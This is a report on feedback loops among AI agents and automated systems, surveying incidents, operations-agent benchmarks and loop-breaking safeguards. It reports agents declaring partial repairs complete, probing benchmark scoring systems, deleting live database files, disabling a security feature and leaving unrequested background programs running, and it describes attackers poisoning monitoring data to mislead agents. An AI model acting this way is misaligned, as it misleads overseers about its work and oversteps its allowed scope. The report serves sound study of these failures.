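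On January 15, 2026, a ticket about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, gathered about 4,600 automatic entries. One script added a label to show that the ticket needed attention, and another removed it because it wrongly treated the account that had added the label as lacking permission. Several other tickets had the same problem that day. Both scripts ran under the name gemini-cli, which made the loop seem more novel than it was. The entries repeated the same wording, and commenters on frontpage who looked into the loop concluded that what looked like a dispute between AI agents was a conflict between two ordinary scripts, probably with no language model involved.

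AI agents were more directly involved in a loop in July 2026 on OneDev, software for managing code and tickets. A user had several AI agents that addressed one another in ticket comments. Siddiqui's *Thousands of comments created after removing AI user entitlement permissions* reports that after the user withdrew a general permission for agents to interact, one agent mentioned another and OneDev posted a refusal in the second agent's name. The refusal mentioned the first agent, so OneDev checked permissions again, in the other direction, and posted another refusal. This continued until the server hung.

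Siddiqui then ran a script to delete about 8,000 of the comments, but OneDev recorded each deletion as a new entry, and the resulting list crashed the browser. A later database search found another 11,447 refusals. OneDev's support desk advised keeping the agents disabled during the clean-up so the loop could not resume.

This is one of the closest documented matches to a loop between agents and an automated responder. An agent's comment triggered a permission check, the check produced a refusal, and the refusal triggered the next check. But the loop needed no further output from the agents' models after the first comment, because OneDev wrote the refusals itself. The permission check, which was meant to limit what the agents could do, did far more damage than the conversation it prevented would have done.

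A loop at Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, affected many more people. On March 12, 2026, chats and emails were slow or failed for some customers in its European region for about three and a half hours. Zendesk's *Post mortem March 12 2026 Support All Pods Intermittent Issues* (2026) traces the problem to an AI support agent whose default reply pointed to an inactive dialogue. Internal services processed the same conversations repeatedly and ran short of resources. Engineers added memory, which did not restore stability, then changed the code to stop the loop. Zendesk plans to improve the isolation between agents, which suggests that one customer's badly configured agent could disrupt a whole region.

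Here too, the public explanation points to a configuration error rather than a model's choice. An older incident is the clearest case of an AI agent keeping a loop going with its own replies. On September 11, 2024, a support agent from the e-commerce company Gorgias answered its own messages for two and a half hours, until staff reversed a recent change, according to Gorgias' *AI Agent loop answer* (2024). A language model presumably wrote those replies, but the report doesn't give their content or number.

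Fixed replies may be more likely to loop than a model's replies, because a model that can read the whole conversation might detect the repetition and stop. But if a model words each reply differently, a filter could have more trouble recognising the replies as automatic. The published cases are too few and too brief to show which effect is stronger.

People can also be part of the cycle. In a Zendesk forum thread, *Messaging/procedures*, an employee explains that if an automatic reply marks a ticket as solved when the problem remains, the customer's next message can trigger the same reply again. The customer will eventually stop writing, probably dissatisfied, so this loop ends sooner than one between machines.

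### Whether to exempt known agents

A company that wants fewer false alarms can set its security software to ignore some actions when a known AI agent carries them out. This would also remove the refusals that prompt an agent to change its method, but the software would then miss malicious activity under the agent's name too.

Fishbein argues that, for most security teams, the most valuable step is to adjust old rules that fire on routine agent work. False alarms take up analysts' time and make real problems harder to notice. In one of Intezer's cases, an agent that needed a single stored credential copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file. An analyst busy with alerts that mislabel an ordinary installer as ransomware could easily miss that.

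Some companies already make such exceptions. *FP*, a user's post on the forum of the security company Rapid7, describes a high-priority alert that fired whenever Claude Code checked which versions of Python were installed. The user's team silenced the rule for any command containing text that Claude Code normally adds. They considered also checking which program had issued the command but decided that the text alone was enough. That seems too lenient, because the text isn't secret and its presence doesn't prove that Claude Code wrote the command.

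The Hacker News, a security news site, suggests a narrower approach. A company could stop alerts about routine execution when a known agent is the parent program or the download comes from a reputable source, but it should keep the rules on credentials. Sophos expects to tune some rules for known agents and thinks others should fire regardless of who starts the action. So the disagreement is mostly about how broad the exemptions should be.

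Based on Intezer's figures, a company that ignored every AI-related alert would avoid roughly 16 false alarms for each genuine risk it missed. Across the whole data set, that would have hidden about 4,200 risks. Few of these would have led to a breach soon, but some involved agents that opened connections from company computers to the public internet.

An Elastic investigation from July 2026 found serious activity under a trusted agent's name. Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac with fewer permission prompts than usual. Programs it had started sent a username and password to a public web address, made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background programs to keep that connection open after a restart. An exemption for everything under Claude Code would have hidden all of this.

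Elastic did not conclude that an attacker was responsible. The developer may have been using the agent to manage a private dashboard remotely, and the records fit both that explanation and a more serious one. The case therefore shows that high-risk actions can happen under an agent's name, but not that attackers exploit exemptions. The alerts were useful either way, because a company would want to know that a service on an employee's laptop had become publicly accessible. Elastic advises against closing such alerts just because a coding agent is the parent program.

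Separate evidence shows that attackers also use agents. Sophos reported that in May 2026 an attacker worked through a commercial coding assistant inside a customer's network, so defenders cannot assume that activity is harmless because it comes from a known agent. Sophos' *Fake AI real malware attackers impersonating AI brands* covers a year of casework in which 86 cases were tagged for AI involvement, and analysts confirmed 34 of them as adversarial AI activity. Some of the 34 may not have involved a trusted agent on the victim's computer. They are also few compared with tens of thousands of false alarms, but a single missed intrusion can cost a company more than years of unnecessary alerts.

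An exemption also depends on identifying the agent correctly. Elastic's rule for multiple detections recognises agents mainly by their program names, which other software could copy. A false name leads at worst to an extra alert under a rule like this, but in an exemption it would suppress an alert. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft is testing a different approach, in which Defender finds AI tools on a computer and protects some agents from abuse. *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Corde as saying that conventional endpoint protection often cannot monitor what happens inside agent platforms. His company sells security products for AI, but if he is right, most of a defender's information about an agent may be alerts about its outward actions.

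Exempting only routine execution would partly weaken feedback loops. An agent that gets its installer on the first attempt has no reason to try a second method. But credential access made up 56.2% of the blocking hits in Sophos' data, so more than half of the hits would remain, including those that defenders are most likely to treat as an attack.

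## Experiments with agents that repair or defend systems

In August 2026, the engineer Tane (2026) proposed in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that AI agents should respond first to system alerts and page a person only when they cannot work out what is wrong. Hochstein, another engineer, replied the next day, warning that agents' failed repairs could make a complex incident worse before any person joins.

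Tane argues that companies keep the number of alerts low because each one may wake an engineer. If an agent reads the alerts instead, a company can run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty, and notice small changes before they become outages. Tane says the agent should normally investigate and then propose a fix as a pull request, with its evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. A diagram in his post also shows "automation" applying a fix directly. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a company on it.

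Hochstein bases his argument on complexity, as he did with his older conjecture about reliability features. A control system that must handle many situations has to be complex, and AI agents can handle far more situations than an autoscaler. But people find it hard to predict what such a complex program will do. Hochstein cites a conference talk in which OpenAI described agents that pursued their goals in ways no colleague would have considered reasonable. He expects better models to be even harder to predict.

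The two positions are closer than they look. If an engineer approves every repair, an agent can't make a series of failed repairs on its own, so Hochstein's scenario can happen only on the "automation" branch of Tane's diagram. But a company that requires these approvals still needs an engineer on call. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) also argues that the bottleneck is deciding whether to apply a repair, gather more evidence, call a person or do nothing, rather than proposing the repair.

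Some companies already use a cautious version. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company's Claude model checks each relevant alert against a written list of criteria, then decides whether to page someone or let the problem wait until morning. A wrong decision can delay a repair or wake someone unnecessarily, but it doesn't itself change the failing system.

Experiments can inform this dispute by measuring how often failed repairs make a system worse and how often agents recognise that their repairs have failed.

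### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Researchers usually test operations agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that are scored automatically. In a typical problem, the benchmark starts a small online application on Kubernetes, introduces a fault such as a wrong network port, and gives the agent limited time to restore service. Two early benchmarks are AIOpsLab and ITBench.

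Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, used both to test a team of four AI agents that detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and, if necessary, undo the repair. The team follows a rule that a repair must not leave the system worse than it was. To apply the rule, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

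The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS blocks commands it could not reverse, or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup location instead of deleting it.

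Chen and colleagues prove that severity after any completed or undone repair never exceeds its starting value. The proof is short because each repair either passes the test or is undone. But it assumes that the undo step restores the old state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. The proof also covers only what the formula counts, so a repair that silenced an alert without fixing anything would pass the test.

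The rule allows a system to get worse during a repair. In one of the paper's illustrations, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the severity to 15. Meanwhile, a lock prevents the other STRATUS agents from changing anything.

An autoscaler or a health check does not wait for that lock. It could react to the temporary peak by moving traffic or adding servers, and the undo step would not reverse this because it covers only the agent's own commands. The undo step could also reverse too much. If STRATUS recorded a service with ten copies and an autoscaler has since raised the number to fifteen, restoring the recorded state could remove five copies during a surge. These collisions are inferences from the design, not test results, but Chen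 and colleagues list the lack of control over simultaneous changes as a limitation.

Retrying helped STRATUS little unless it first undid the damage from its previous attempt. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 6 with the same model. STRATUS solved 2 when it could make only one attempt, and 3 when it could keep trying but not undo its failures. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs made the system harder and harder to save. This is the best experimental support for the mechanism Hochstein describes, although it comes from 13 problems and a model from 2024.

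STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, but this is weaker evidence that it can repair real faults. In eight problems, it restarted the failing programs one by one, and the faults disappeared because the tool that had introduced them did not recognise the new copies. A real configuration error would remain after a restart.

### Harder faults and newer models

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the STRATUS team, presents a benchmark of 90 problems, including faulty disks, operating system errors and several faults at once. The researchers tested STRATUS and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with models from early 2026. Depending on the agent and the model, 40% to 79% of repairs succeeded. STRATUS with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83% of 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, so these older benchmarks had become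 fairly easy.

SREGym is especially useful here because it includes metastable failures. In one problem, a hotel booking application receives 3,000 requests a second, times out each one after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes all the requests fail together, and in the worst case the retries raise the load to about 93,000 requests a second.

Each metastable problem combines a visible error, such as the retry setting, with a hidden limit on computing capacity. The agents reliably found the visible error, but no agent identified both parts in any run. They sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the application, which cleared the repeated requests. In one run on a different problem, the agent blamed a network rule that did not exist and tried to repair it, so the loop continued.

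An agent that cannot recognise a feedback loop seems unlikely to notice when it is part of one. But newer models may do better, and the 13 problems with new kinds of failure are a small sample.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 trials. The 20 tasks use three realistic applications, one of which is a workplace chat service with 47 running components. The agent has an hour, and its score then depends on two hidden checks. The first checks whether the service works under continuing traffic, and the second checks whether the repair survives a restart, preserves data and stays within the permitted scope. The best configuration passed 64% of its trials.

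Many of the failures happened after the agent had found the answer. In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these trials passed. In 340 of the 1,638, the service had not recovered when the agent declared the repair complete. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left damage that the agent had not cleared.

In another 329 trials, the agent had the full repair in place but failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe this as agents undoing their own success. For example, 38 agents set the correct limit on database connections and later raised it too far. This resembles the late corrections in the server model, but Fu and colleagues do not show that delayed readings caused the extra changes.

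Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making changes. Some of this gap may exist because agents kept working when an attempt was already going badly. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

The most important result for Tane's proposal is that agents usually declared partial repairs complete. In the 595 trials where agents applied only part of the solution to a task with several faults, they declared the work complete in 549 and passed in only 15. Tane wants an agent to page a person when it is stuck, but an agent that wrongly considers the incident over has no reason to page anyone.

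### Which tests count damage

A benchmark can reward harmful repairs if it checks only whether the original fault is gone. In AIOpsLab, a repair passes if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench, it passes when the alert clears. The table compares what the scores measure. The success rates are not comparable because the tasks and models differ.

| Benchmark | Repair tasks | Highest success rate in these tests | Damage from a repair |
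|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 13 | 69% (STRATUS, GPT-4o) | Counts only if a service is down at the end |
| ITBench | 18 | 50% (STRATUS, GPT-4o) | Does not count |
| SREGym | 90 | 79% (STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6) | Counts only if the system is unhealthy at the end |
| InfraBench | 12 | 78% (Claude Code, Fable 5) | Counts on some tasks |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | 64% (Codex, GPT-6 Astra) | Counts |

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of agents and models on containers, virtual machines and physical servers. An agent that breaks a route or makes a neighbouring machine unreachable fails the checks that depend on that route or machine. The agents passed 92% of the checks that the service worked, 81% of the checks that the repair lasted, and 39% of the checks that they had cleaned up, though the cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one of those tasks, agents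 almost always left in place a marker that showed the incident as open. In a company with several automated responders, such a marker could lead a ticketing bot or another agent to work on a fault that no longer exists.

Plainly destructive commands were rare. A review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged 27, of which 22 were attempts to inspect the scoring system. The others included deleting live database files and switching off a security feature on seven machines. The review may have missed some, so these counts are minimums. Agents can also do harm while looking for a fault. With 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent at least once opened a damaged database before saving the database's log of recent changes. Doing so can destroy the information needed to recover the database.

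*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured harm to healthy services. The researchers introduced five kinds of fault into an application with 30 components and repeated each 100 times. When a language model applied its own repairs, the system recovered in 64% of trials, but 26% of the healthy services got worse. With a fixed script that matched each fault to a standard repair, the system recovered in 66% of trials and 20% of the healthy services got worse. For a memory leak, the model's repairs harmed 35% of healthy services, because an aggressive restart caused failures in three services that depended on the restarted one.

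This comparison suggests that much of the danger comes from automatic repairs in general rather than from language models. The evidence is weak because it covers one application and an unnamed model of roughly GPT-4's ability, and because some results are hard to reconcile. For example, the researchers added a gate that sends risky repairs to a person. Making the gate more lenient raised the recovery rate in one test, but removing it lowered the rate in another.

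Human engineers also make mistakes, so agents should be compared with them. Fu and colleagues cite such a comparison from a separate benchmark of database faults, in which human administrators safely repaired 93% of cases and the best automated system 18%. Databases may be unusually difficult for agents, because a careless change can lose data permanently.

### Other responders in the tests

Most of these benchmarks run on Kubernetes, which automatically restarts failed programs, so at least one automated responder was usually active. When an agent deletes a failing program, Kubernetes usually starts a new copy, which helped STRATUS in ITBench. But none of the headline results separates out cases in which an autoscaler, a rate limiter or a second agent reacted to the repair.

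In Incident-Arena, the model providers' misuse filters also acted on the agents, sometimes blocking legitimate repair work as suspected hacking. The researchers retried up to three times, which usually worked, and counted the trial as a failure if it didn't. In a live outage, such blocks would delay the repair, and an agent that automatically retried after each one would be in a small retry loop.

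*DiagDBench* (2026), a benchmark of database faults, contains the closest match to a loop between a model's decisions and another program. In one example, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra worked on a database slowed by a stuck transaction and recurring background jobs. The agent kept closing database connections as replacements appeared, and after ten rounds the database was only modestly faster. Human administrators commented that the agent should have traced the connections to the program that kept opening them, and that closing active sessions can disrupt other people's work.

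The jobs may have opened new connections because the agent had closed the earlier ones, which would make this a complete feedback loop between a model's decisions and ordinary automation. They may instead have opened them on a schedule, regardless of what the agent did. In either case the disturbance did not grow, so this example is a stalemate rather than a runaway.

### False signals

An operations agent relies on alerts, logs and measurements, which can mislead it even when nobody intends them to. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding brief, harmless disturbances to SREGym, such as a restart of an unrelated program. Two disturbances started every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. The share of correct diagnoses fell for every combination of agent and model, by about 10 percentage points in three of the four. STRATUS's repair success rate with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 61%,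 but the other combinations repaired about as many faults as without the disturbances.

The agents tended to treat the first plausible irregularity as the cause. In one problem, a shop's website had lost a setting it needed. STRATUS focused on another program's low memory limit, Claude Code focused on the monitoring tools, and neither examined the website. Other responders constantly create such irregularities when they restart programs or move traffic. An agent that repairs one of these side effects could cause the next. SREGym could not show this because its disturbances followed a schedule and did not react to the agent.

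A false alert can also lead an agent to change something that works. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents by telling them that their correct work is faulty. In one task, an agent has rightly updated a project's automatic testing software and may restore the outdated version after the false accusation. Another task tests whether one error leads to another, with the agent deleting a valid workshop reminder and then announcing that the workshop is cancelled. The accusations come as messages, not as alerts from a monitoring system, so the comparison with operations work is indirect.

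Pasquini and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) that an attacker can deliberately manipulate monitoring data to lead an operations agent to choose a harmful repair. Monitoring systems record what outsiders send to a service, so an attacker can influence the agent's evidence without access to the agent. The forged traffic that led hosting companies to block Tor relays worked in a similar way. An operations agent with broad permissions could make many mistakes that a firewall with a fixed rule could not.

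### Loops between agents in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own virtual machines, email, chat and the ability to run commands, and ran them for two weeks. Twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents were personal assistants rather than operations agents, but the study shows what happens when agents run continuously with few limits.

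In one unplanned incident, two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. The researchers later found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more, so the loop was not self-sustaining and the owner had overreacted.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways. When they asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. When they asked two agents to compare notes, one mistook its own messages for a twin's, but it recognized the mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes. The agents continued for long only when the researchers told them to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. That exchange lasted at least nine days.

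The nine-day exchange is therefore evidence that agents follow such an instruction without establishing when to stop, but not that they fall into loops by themselves. It used only about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, while an average trial in Incident-Arena used 4 million.

In the remaining attempt, a researcher asked an agent to record the time of its last check in a file and watch whether the file became outdated. The agent could have done this itself for a while. Instead, it started two background programs with no condition for stopping, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, the agent correctly predicted that it would waste resources and cause conflicts, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

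The researchers had designed the request to provoke a loop, but nobody had asked for permanent programs. This seems more worrying than the long conversation, because such programs keep running after the agent has moved on. An engineer who stopped the agent during an outage might find that its last repair was still running. Shapira and colleagues tried only to show that this can happen and did not estimate how often it does.

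### Simulated network defence

Experiments on network defence measure the harm from needless action more explicitly. The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which a program defends a simulated company network against an intruder. Most entrants have trained their programs with reinforcement learning and not used language models, so the results mainly concern automated responders.

In the second challenge, the defender loses 0.1 points for every turn the intruder controls an ordinary user's computer, 1 point for every turn it controls an important server, and 10 points whenever it disrupts the network's main operational server. The defender can remove the intruder from a machine by wiping it and restoring it from a clean copy, but loses 1 point for doing so because this interrupts whoever is using the machine.

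These penalties determine how likely an intrusion must be before a defender should restore a machine. If an intruder would otherwise stay on a server for 20 turns, restoring the server is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 5%. For a user's computer, the chance would have to be above 50%. These figures leave out the risk that the intruder spreads, which would lower both thresholds. A program trained on this score will therefore restore servers on weak evidence, and most of those restorations could be unnecessary.

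The fourth challenge adds simulated users and several defending programs working at the same time. The defenders lose points when users cannot do their work or reach a service, including when a defender has blocked the connection. This scoring more closely reflects the disruption that isolating a healthy machine causes in practice.

Neither score measures how other automated systems would respond, as they did after the isolation in the laptop example. In the simulations, a needless restoration carries a fixed or short-lived penalty, and no ticketing bot or failover system reacts to it. A defender that scores well could still have too high a loop gain in a company's network.

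### How far the results carry over to live systems

Benchmarks probably make operations agents look worse than they would in everyday use. They use deliberately difficult faults, while many of the alerts that Tane wants agents to handle are false or trivial. Companies also have backups, gradual releases and engineers who can step in.

The benchmarks, however, provide little evidence of whether agents handle false alarms well. According to the comparison by Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab is the only one of the five that includes any cases in which the right decision is to change nothing, and it does so only partially. An agent that always makes a repair would therefore rarely lose points for it.

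The worst incidents, however, are more complex than the tests. Incident-Arena's largest application has 47 components, whereas the outages at AWS and Microsoft spread through far larger systems and involved many responders. A failed repair in a benchmark also ends when the time runs out, but in a live system other responders and agents would react to it. A person would then have to work out which changes came from the original fault and which from the repairs.

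Reports from companies that use operations agents are more encouraging. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists several. One system assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and shortened the search for causes by 26%. Another shortened diagnosis by 77% over six months. For a third, after more than a year in use, 7.1% of errors or outcomes reportedly came from the agent's mistakes.

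The review calls these "agent-induced errors", which could mean anything from a wrong suggestion that an engineer rejects to a harmful change in a running system. In every case, the company that built the agent supplied the figures, and nobody has replicated them.

The experiments support Hochstein's claim that failed repairs can make a fault harder to fix, and they give reason to doubt that agents will reliably page a person when they should. They don't show how often these failures would turn a difficult incident into a much larger one. Tane's more cautious version, in which an engineer approves each repair, remains largely untested because the benchmarks measure what agents do alone. Its success would depend on whether an engineer who has just been woken can recognise a bad repair from the evidence the agent selects.

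## Safeguards that break loops, and how they fail

A feedback loop dies out if any one of its links becomes weak enough, so engineers can choose where to intervene. They can limit how often a program repeats an action, slow a responder down, mark automatic messages so that other programs ignore them, give each resource one owner, or restrict the agent. Most of these safeguards are older than AI agents, and the evidence on how they fail comes mainly from email, cloud services and internet routing. Their effect on a loop that includes a language model's decisions is largely inferred.

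### Fewer repeats

A retry limit caps the number of attempts a program makes for one request. It does little when programs call one another in layers, because the limits multiply, as in the earlier example where one tap on a phone led to 64 database requests.

A retry budget instead caps retries as a share of all the traffic a program sends. Conference slides from USENIX, an association of computing engineers, give 10% as an example. A program with 90 new requests could then add at most 10 retries, which would raise its load by about 11%. Three layers, each with this budget, would raise the load by at most 37%.

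A token bucket can enforce a retry budget by adding part of a token for each success and removing a whole one for each retry. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) gives an example in which each success adds a tenth of a token, so ten successes allow one retry. The client can retry freely while failures are rare, but it soon runs out of tokens when most requests fail.

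After its outages in August 2026, GitHub began applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to the traffic between its own services. These should help with retries like those its gateway made on August 17, but may not help with the larger loop that day, because the extra Copilot requests came from editors on users' computers.

Budgets also work less well when there are many small clients. Brooker simulated the same total number of requests from 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. With 1,000 clients, each sent so little traffic that its bucket, which started full, emptied too slowly, and the clients retried almost as if they had no budget. A guaranteed minimum makes this worse. Oliver (2016) shows how to set up a budget in Finagle, a software library for connecting services, with a minimum of 5 retries a second. With that setting, 10,000 clients could together send 50,000 retries a second.

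Randomised waiting spreads retries out so that clients don't all return at once. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that waiting helps with a short spike, but when many independent clients face a long overload, it only postpones their work, and the postponed requests can delay recovery. Waiting does reduce the load when each client finishes one request before it starts the next. A single AI agent usually works this way because it needs the result of one command to choose another, but an agent that starts background programs does not.

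A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once too many have failed. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends circuit breakers for every outside service that an AI agent depends on. In its example, the breaker stops calls when half of all requests within 60 seconds return errors or five requests in a row time out, then tests for recovery every 30 seconds.

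Circuit breakers work poorly when a service fails only in part, as large services often do. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, imagines a database that keeps names from A to H on one server. If that server is overloaded, a breaker either cuts off everyone, including users whose names start with T, or does nothing useful. Breakers can also lengthen recovery by holding back work that the service could already handle, according to an article from the IEEE Computer Society. AWS advises companies to store the breaker's state where every agent can read it. That would give each agent better information than its own few requests provide, but one wrong reading could cut off all the agents at once.

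Budgets and breakers also share the weakness that each operates locally, whereas *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that the damage arises from the whole network of calls. An AI agent's retries could easily escape a retry budget for this reason. If a program used up its budget and returned an error, and the agent ran it again, the program would treat the agent's retry as a new request, which the budget does not restrict.

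### Slower and less sensitive reactions

Suppose an autoscaler adds a server when the average load is above 70% and removes one when it is below 70%. Demand is steady and would fully occupy 2.2 servers. Three servers run at 73%, so the autoscaler adds a fourth. Four run at 55%, so it removes one, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If the autoscaler removes servers only when the load is below 50%, it stays at four.

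The gap between the two thresholds must be wider for smaller services. When demand equals 0.8 of one server's capacity, one server runs at 80% and two run at 40%, so the same autoscaler swings between one and two. To prevent this when scaling up from n servers, the lower threshold can be at most 70% × n/(n + 1), which is 52.5% for three servers but only 35% for one. Settings that worked in tests on a large service could therefore fail on a small one.

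A cooldown makes a responder wait after each action before acting again. In the earlier server model, two responders together overcorrected because their readings were one step old. If both skip a step after each correction, the next reading they act on includes that correction's effect, so the swings shrink as they did in the version without delay. However, neither responder can react to a new surge during the cooldown.

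Internet routers use both methods. By default, a router that has just announced a route to a neighbour holds back further changes to that route for 30 seconds. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) notes that this cooldown cannot suppress a link that fails repeatedly over longer periods. For such links, many routers also keep a penalty score for each route. By default, a Cisco router stops using a route when its score exceeds 2,000, halves the score every 15 minutes, and uses the route again when the score falls below 750.

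A route whose penalty reaches 2,500 points stays out of use for about 26 minutes, until its penalty falls to 750. With a single threshold of 2,000, it would return after 5 minutes, but the next failure would add 1,000 points and immediately remove it again. A route that returns at 750 can fail once more and stay in use.

### Marks that identify automatic actions

Two programs that answer each other will stop if each can recognise the other's messages as automatic. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), published as the mail standard RFC 3834, recommends that every automatic reply carry the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" and that no program automatically answer a message marked this way. It also recommends that an out-of-office program wait several days, seven by default, before repeating the same reply to the same sender. Two programs that follow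 this rule would stop after one reply each, even if they ignored the marks. The standard also recommends sending each reply to only one address, so that a loop cannot multiply.

The mark works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. Moore concedes that the measures cannot entirely prevent attacks, because senders can easily forge addresses. The standard covers only email, so it would not have applied to the ticket comments that hung the OneDev server. An AI agent that writes through its user's mail account might send messages without the mark, because the mail program could treat them as the user's own.

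GitHub attaches the mark to a program's credentials. Developers can set up workflows, automated jobs that start when something happens in a project, such as a change to the code. GitHub gives each workflow a default token. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most actions a workflow takes with this token do not start another workflow. If two label scripts like those in the Gemini CLI loop both used the default token, neither could start the other.

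There are two exceptions: a workflow can deliberately start another through dedicated commands, and if it opens or updates a pull request, the resulting workflows wait until a person with write access approves them. A developer can avoid the restrictions, including the approval, by giving the workflow a personal access token or an app's token, which GitHub describes as the way to start one workflow from another on purpose. An agent that uses its developer's personal token would therefore lack the mark, and its actions could start workflows as any other user's can.

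AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, records in each event how many times it has already led to the same function. After about 16 calls in one chain, Lambda blocks the next call, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. AWS has extended this protection to all its commercial regions (AWS, 2026). It is on by default, but customers who want a recursive design can now switch it off for one function rather than a whole account (AWS, 2024).

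Lambda's protection covers loops among functions and through four other AWS services, but not loops that pass through the database DynamoDB. It works only if the customer's code uses a recent enough version of AWS's software library. If a blocked event came from a message queue, the message keeps returning and Lambda keeps blocking it until the queue reaches its retry limit, so the safeguard produces a small retry loop. Email warnings can arrive 3.5 hours late, although a count of blocked calls is available immediately.

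A limit on chain length may also allow a lot of growth. If every call produced two messages and each carried its own count, 16 rounds could total 65,535 calls. The count is also lost if a program does not copy it from input to output. An AI agent that reads a ticket and then types a command would probably start a new chain at zero.

### One owner for each resource

A lock lets only one program at a time change a resource, but it restrains only programs that check it. A lock like the one in STRATUS would therefore not stop an autoscaler.

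Locks usually need a time limit, because otherwise a program that crashed would keep its lock forever. But time limits can also cause problems. During the AWS outage of October 2025, EC2's leases on physical machines, which work like such locks, expired in large numbers, and the resulting overload delayed recovery.

An arbiter is more flexible because it compares the actions that different programs are about to take. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes one for mobile networks in which several AI controllers share equipment. Each action would come with the assumptions under which it is safe, and a "runtime assurance layer" would accept, modify, delay or reject the action before it reached the network.

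In one example, a controller decides to switch off a radio carrier, a band of frequencies, to save energy, assuming that traffic will stay low. Another controller then predicts a surge and requests more capacity. Just before the carrier is switched off, the arbiter rechecks the assumption, finds that it no longer holds, and reduces the carrier's power instead. If the carrier were already off, the arbiter could switch it back on.

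This second check is the most useful part of the proposal. It would probably have prevented the collision between DNS workers that started the AWS outage, because the slow worker relied on an outdated check.

The same arbiter could help with the laptop in the earlier example. The operations agent's decision to lift the isolation assumes that nothing will trigger it again, which is false while the coding agent still has to install Python. But the arbiter could reject the decision only if it had that assumption on record. Belter and Głąbowski would get assumptions partly from operators' rules and partly from a record of the conditions when the language model made its decision, rather than try to extract them from inside the model. Neither source would necessarily include the coding agent's unfinished task.

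The proposal includes an architecture and a formal model but no experiment. Existing networks based on the open standard O-RAN have simpler arbiters, which mostly apply fixed rules and may reverse a change only after performance has dropped. Belter and Głąbowski leave open how an arbiter should rank goals that have no common measure, such as radio quality and computing cost. There is also little time for checks, since some of these controllers act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Security software that takes a minute or two to isolate a machine would leave more time.

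### Limits on the agent

An action budget limits how many commands an agent can run or attempts it can make. In the alert model, if one attempt in four raises an alert, a budget of 20 attempts would cap the average at 5 further alerts, even when the expected total would otherwise grow without limit.

An agent's budget can run out at a bad moment, for example after the agent has deleted an old configuration but before it has installed the new one. The budget also doesn't cover programs that the agent leaves running, such as the two that an agent started in the *Agents of Chaos* study. If ten agents have separate budgets, the responders still face the combined activity of all ten.

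Reversible steps limit the damage from each attempt, but undoing the agent's own commands does not undo what other responders did in reaction, as STRATUS's design illustrates. Belter and Głąbowski also list reversing complicated actions efficiently as an unsolved problem.

Giving an agent its own identity lets a responder act more precisely. If the coding agent on the laptop had its own account, the security software could suspend that account and leave the developer's other jobs running. GitHub used a similar remedy during the April 2026 outage of its coding agent, when it switched to separate credentials for each installation. A separate identity also lets a company apply different rules to agents, though it is disputed whether those rules should be more lenient. An attacker could also take over the agent's account. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing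 infrastructure that other controls depend on.

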